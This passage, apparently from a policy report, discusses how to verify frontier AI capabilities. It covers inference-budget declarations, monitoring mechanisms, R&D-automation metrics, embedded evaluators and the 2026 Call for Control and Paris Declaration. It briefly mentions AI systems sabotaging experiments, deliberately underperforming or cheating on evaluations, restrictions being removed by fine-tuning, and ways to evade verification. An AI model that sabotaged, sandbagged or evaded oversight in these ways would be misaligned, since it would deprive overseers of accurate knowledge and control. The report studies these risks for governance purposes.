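Under the first proposal, a provider would declare the largest reasoning budget that a customer can set for a single call to the model, and support the declaration with signed technical specifications and audit-quality logs. The second requires tests for dangerous capabilities at that maximum budget, so that testing doesn't miss capabilities that appear only when the model reasons for longer. The third requires providers to keep the model's full written reasoning in high-risk applications and show it to auditors on request.

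A customer can check part of the first declaration by sending a hard problem and seeing where the model stops. But customers can't see what budget the provider's own staff use, or whether a favoured client has a higher one. To check those, an auditor would have to rely on logs written by the provider.

The larger difficulty is that the declaration covers a single call. Caparelli Piochi describes a hacking agent built on a model below the compute threshold. Tested alone at a standard budget, the model scores below the level that would cause concern. In use, the agent searches for weaknesses, tries attacks and looks up newly published software flaws over hundreds of calls. If the declared budget is 100,000 tokens per call and the agent makes 500 calls, it can use 50 million tokens on one task. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that is about 10^19 FLOP, or a hundred-thousandth of a 10^24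 FLOP training run, so a regulator who added it to the training total would not notice the difference.

A budget for the whole task would be more informative, but the provider may not know which calls belong to the same task, especially if the customer's software makes them from several accounts.

Caparelli Piochi acknowledges other gaps. The developer of a downloadable model can only publish a recommended budget, because it doesn't control the computers that run the model. The declaration also misses a small model that learned from a stronger teacher and needs no extra inference. Logged reasoning helps an auditor only if it reflects what produced the answer, which researchers can't yet guarantee.

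*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how models run, and rates each on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". For 15 of the 20, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. However, the top rating means only that the technology exists in a product, not that a regulator could rely on it.

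How well a mechanism works depends on who is trying to defeat it. Ansari considers developers, the businesses that run models, end users, and people who modify a model after release, each at three levels of skill and resources. The mechanisms work reasonably well when the business running the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. He rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the models itself, since it could lie about which model is answering requests or tamper with the equipment meant to verify this. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the restrictions built into it, though controls on the surrounding platform may survive.

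The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, agreed on five, and was one step more pessimistic on the other two.

Cloud companies could do some of the monitoring of inference, as they could for training. A customer who wants thousands of chips for months to train a model is easy to identify, but inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many sent by programs. Reading those requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than recording the size of a training run. Inference monitoring is therefore better suited to a domestic regulator dealing with a few large providers than to treaty inspectors.

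### How much of AI research AI does

Another group of signals measures how far AI companies have automated their own research. If AI systems find better training methods, those methods produce better systems, which may find further improvements. Progress could then speed up before this is visible in any new product.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. They draw on experiments on what AI systems can do, surveys of researchers, records of daily work, and facts about the organisation. Some concern human oversight more than speed, such as how often AI-written code proves faulty or a system tries to sabotage an experiment. The table lists five that relate to the pace of progress, with an innocent explanation for each.

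| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed test score | Falls faster than before | Better data, or tuning to the test |
| Number of AI researchers | Falls | Rivals hired them, or the company cut costs |
| Researchers' use of time | Moves from doing work to checking it | New safety rules require more checking |
| Division of compute | More goes to running models internally | The company is writing more synthetic data |
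| Compute as a share of research spending | Rises | Chips became scarcer, or a large order arrived |

Because every metric has such an alternative, Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. For example, more AI involvement in important decisions would be more worrying if the error rate in AI-written work were also rising.

The first metric in the table is the yearly efficiency factor, which outsiders have estimated at anywhere from 3 to 60. A company could estimate its own factor much more accurately, because it knows how much compute each model used and can test old training recipes against new ones. A regulator could also use that figure to decide when to lower a fixed threshold.

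Outsiders can see few of the metrics. Chan and colleagues think independent researchers could start by estimating headcount and the division of compute from public sources. For more sensitive figures, including compute's share of spending and incidents of sabotage, they suggest that governments collect confidential reports and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. Totals protect trade secrets but can hide a large change at one company. If one of five equally weighted companies doubled its pace while the others stayed the same, the average would rise by only 20%.

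Anthropic has an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In September 2026, it reported a figure of 26%, up from under 1% six months earlier, though people still supervise that work. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figure would be too high if they rated generously, and using a newer model could change it even if the work stayed the same. Having outsiders re-rate a sample would show how serious these problems are.

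Anthropic also found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. That fits its own estimate of a 1.7-fold speed-up, although METR's range includes a doubling.

A steep rise in the index is compatible with a much smaller change in pace. Suppose that research is a fixed list of tasks, done one after another and each taking equally long. Claude now does 26% of them instantly, and the others take as long as before. Research then goes

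1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast

and Claude would have to take over half the tasks to double the pace. Real research is messier. AI also speeds up work that people lead, while some experiments have to wait for chips however quickly an AI system designs them. The index could therefore climb for some time before progress accelerates much, which would make it a useful early signal if anyone knew how the two were related.

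It is hard to base a rule on the index because nobody has yet proposed a value at which a company should limit its work. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both publish measures of automation, but neither has proposed such a value for itself. Chan and colleagues don't offer one either. A company that expected a rule could also easily redefine "leads".

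### Evaluators with inside access

A capability threshold imposes a duty when a model can do something specific, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon or carry out a research project alone. It addresses the danger directly and needs no adjustment when training becomes more efficient. But someone has to determine what the model can do, and the developer has reasons to prefer a low estimate of its abilities.

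An outside evaluator sees the public product, with its refusals and spending limits. To find out what the model can do, the evaluator needs the strongest internal version, a way to switch off the refusals, plenty of inference compute and a suitable harness. Access to the model's reasoning and the company's logs also helps show whether the model cheated or deliberately did badly.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months and can follow models as they develop. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Audits are narrower because auditors examine particular records or claims at set times. Interviews can reveal projects that don't appear in the records, and whistleblowers can report them without being asked.

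METR's stay at Anthropic let it include unreleased models in its estimate of the company's pace, but most of the supporting evidence remains secret. Readers have to trust METR's judgement and, like METR, trust that Anthropic showed it everything relevant.

Trust in an evaluator depends partly on the terms on which the evaluator works. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to return next year has a reason to soften criticism. A legal right of entry would help, as would a duty to report to a regulator and a ban on dismissing evaluators for unwelcome findings.

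Inside access also doesn't make the measurements precise. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. If a law imposed duties once a model's time horizon reached 24 hours, even an evaluator with full access could not tell whether this model qualified. Tests for a specific dangerous skill may give clearer results, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much uncertainty to accept.

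States would have difficulty proving to each other that they have disclosed everything. Barnett notes that a government unwilling to open its military data centres may be just as unwilling to open classified research programmes. Its rivals would remain suspicious even if no such programme existed. Researchers could also move to a country that refuses to let them be interviewed.

### Why better signals need more access

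The table applies the four tests to each proposal. The ratings are judgements, and they assume that a domestic regulator is doing the monitoring.

| Signal | Tracks capability? | Early? | Can an outsider check it? | Costly to fake? | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company revenue | Weakly | No | Yes, through audited accounts | Yes | Accounts |
| Research spending | Weakly | Yes | Partly | Moderately | Detailed accounts |
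| Total company compute | Moderately | Yes | Partly, from chips and power | Yes | Chip and rental records |
| Declared inference budget | Only together with a test | At deployment | Partly, for public services | No | Settings and logs |
| Research-automation metrics | Indirectly | Possibly very early | Only a few of them | Mostly no | Internal records and staff |
| Capability tests by inside evaluators | Closely | Yes, before release | Only through the evaluators | Moderately | Best models, logs and staff |
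| Interviews and whistleblowers | Varies | Sometimes | Partly | Yes, if many people know | Staff |

The signals that outsiders can check most easily, such as revenue and chips, provide the least information about any particular model. Outsiders can track these through sales, deliveries and waste heat. Capability lies in files and working methods that a company can keep internal, so assessing it more accurately requires access inside the company.

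Access creates risks for the developer too. An evaluator who can test a model without its safeguards could misuse or leak it, and one who reads the training code learns trade secrets. A domestic regulator can deal with these risks through confidentiality rules and penalties, but two rival governments can't rely on a shared court to enforce such rules. Harack and colleagues therefore proposed a neutral data centre where each side could test the other's models without seeing them.

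The more certain an observer has to be, the more access it needs. Barnett points out that rules based on legal liability, or on companies' reports about their own safety work, may not need comprehensive monitoring of training runs. A government that wants assurance that its rival has stopped training dangerous models needs far more access, and it also has to let the rival's inspectors in.

### The Call for Control and what followed

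In September 2026, a group of political leaders asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, "enable verification", and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), also asks companies for mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

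Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call on 21 September. Its 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission, included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the Call.

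The Call is not binding and names no thresholds. An institution would have to choose them, agree on tests and decide who could demand access to a model. The institution would also need the cooperation of the two countries whose companies build most of the leading models, and neither country has signed the Call.

On 9 November, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a more detailed declaration, also known as the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites the September Call as part of its groundwork. Signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of results in a standard format, which could reduce the confusion caused by different harnesses. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and developers promise to disclose capabilities and known risks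 and to be able to shut models down, even during training and internal use.

The commitment on access is weaker because developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them room to refuse. The declaration sets no capability threshold and creates no institution, though its signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the text sets no shared risk limits and reports a French safety group's complaint that it is too weak. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced.

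Sources disagree about who signed. Stanciuc and BetaKit count six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's text adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Japan's Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. Leaders of those three countries took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The longer list of countries may therefore include participants who hadn't signed, or the press may have used an early version. On either list, France joined several countries that had already backed the September Call. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, attended.

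The US and China have opened their own talks. After a summit in Washington in late September, the White House announced both a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry welcomed the dialogue but also wants the UN to have a central role. China did not sign the September Call, but its position on the UN's role is fairly close to the Call's.

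Incident reports need much less access than capability tests, which probably explains why the US and Chinese governments could agree on them. They also come late, since something has to go wrong first. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology analyst Paul Triolo says each country would first need to make its major companies report serious incidents at home. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

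Bessent said on 10 November that the countries also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sharing methods could make the two countries' results easier to compare, but it wouldn't let either test the other's models. President Trump had already ruled out going much further. He told reporters after the September summit that the US led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

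Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Export controls work best when the US knows where its chips are, but they give China more reason to hide the chips it obtained in spite of them. This works against the dialogue, because almost any agreement that inspectors could verify would start with an inventory of those chips.
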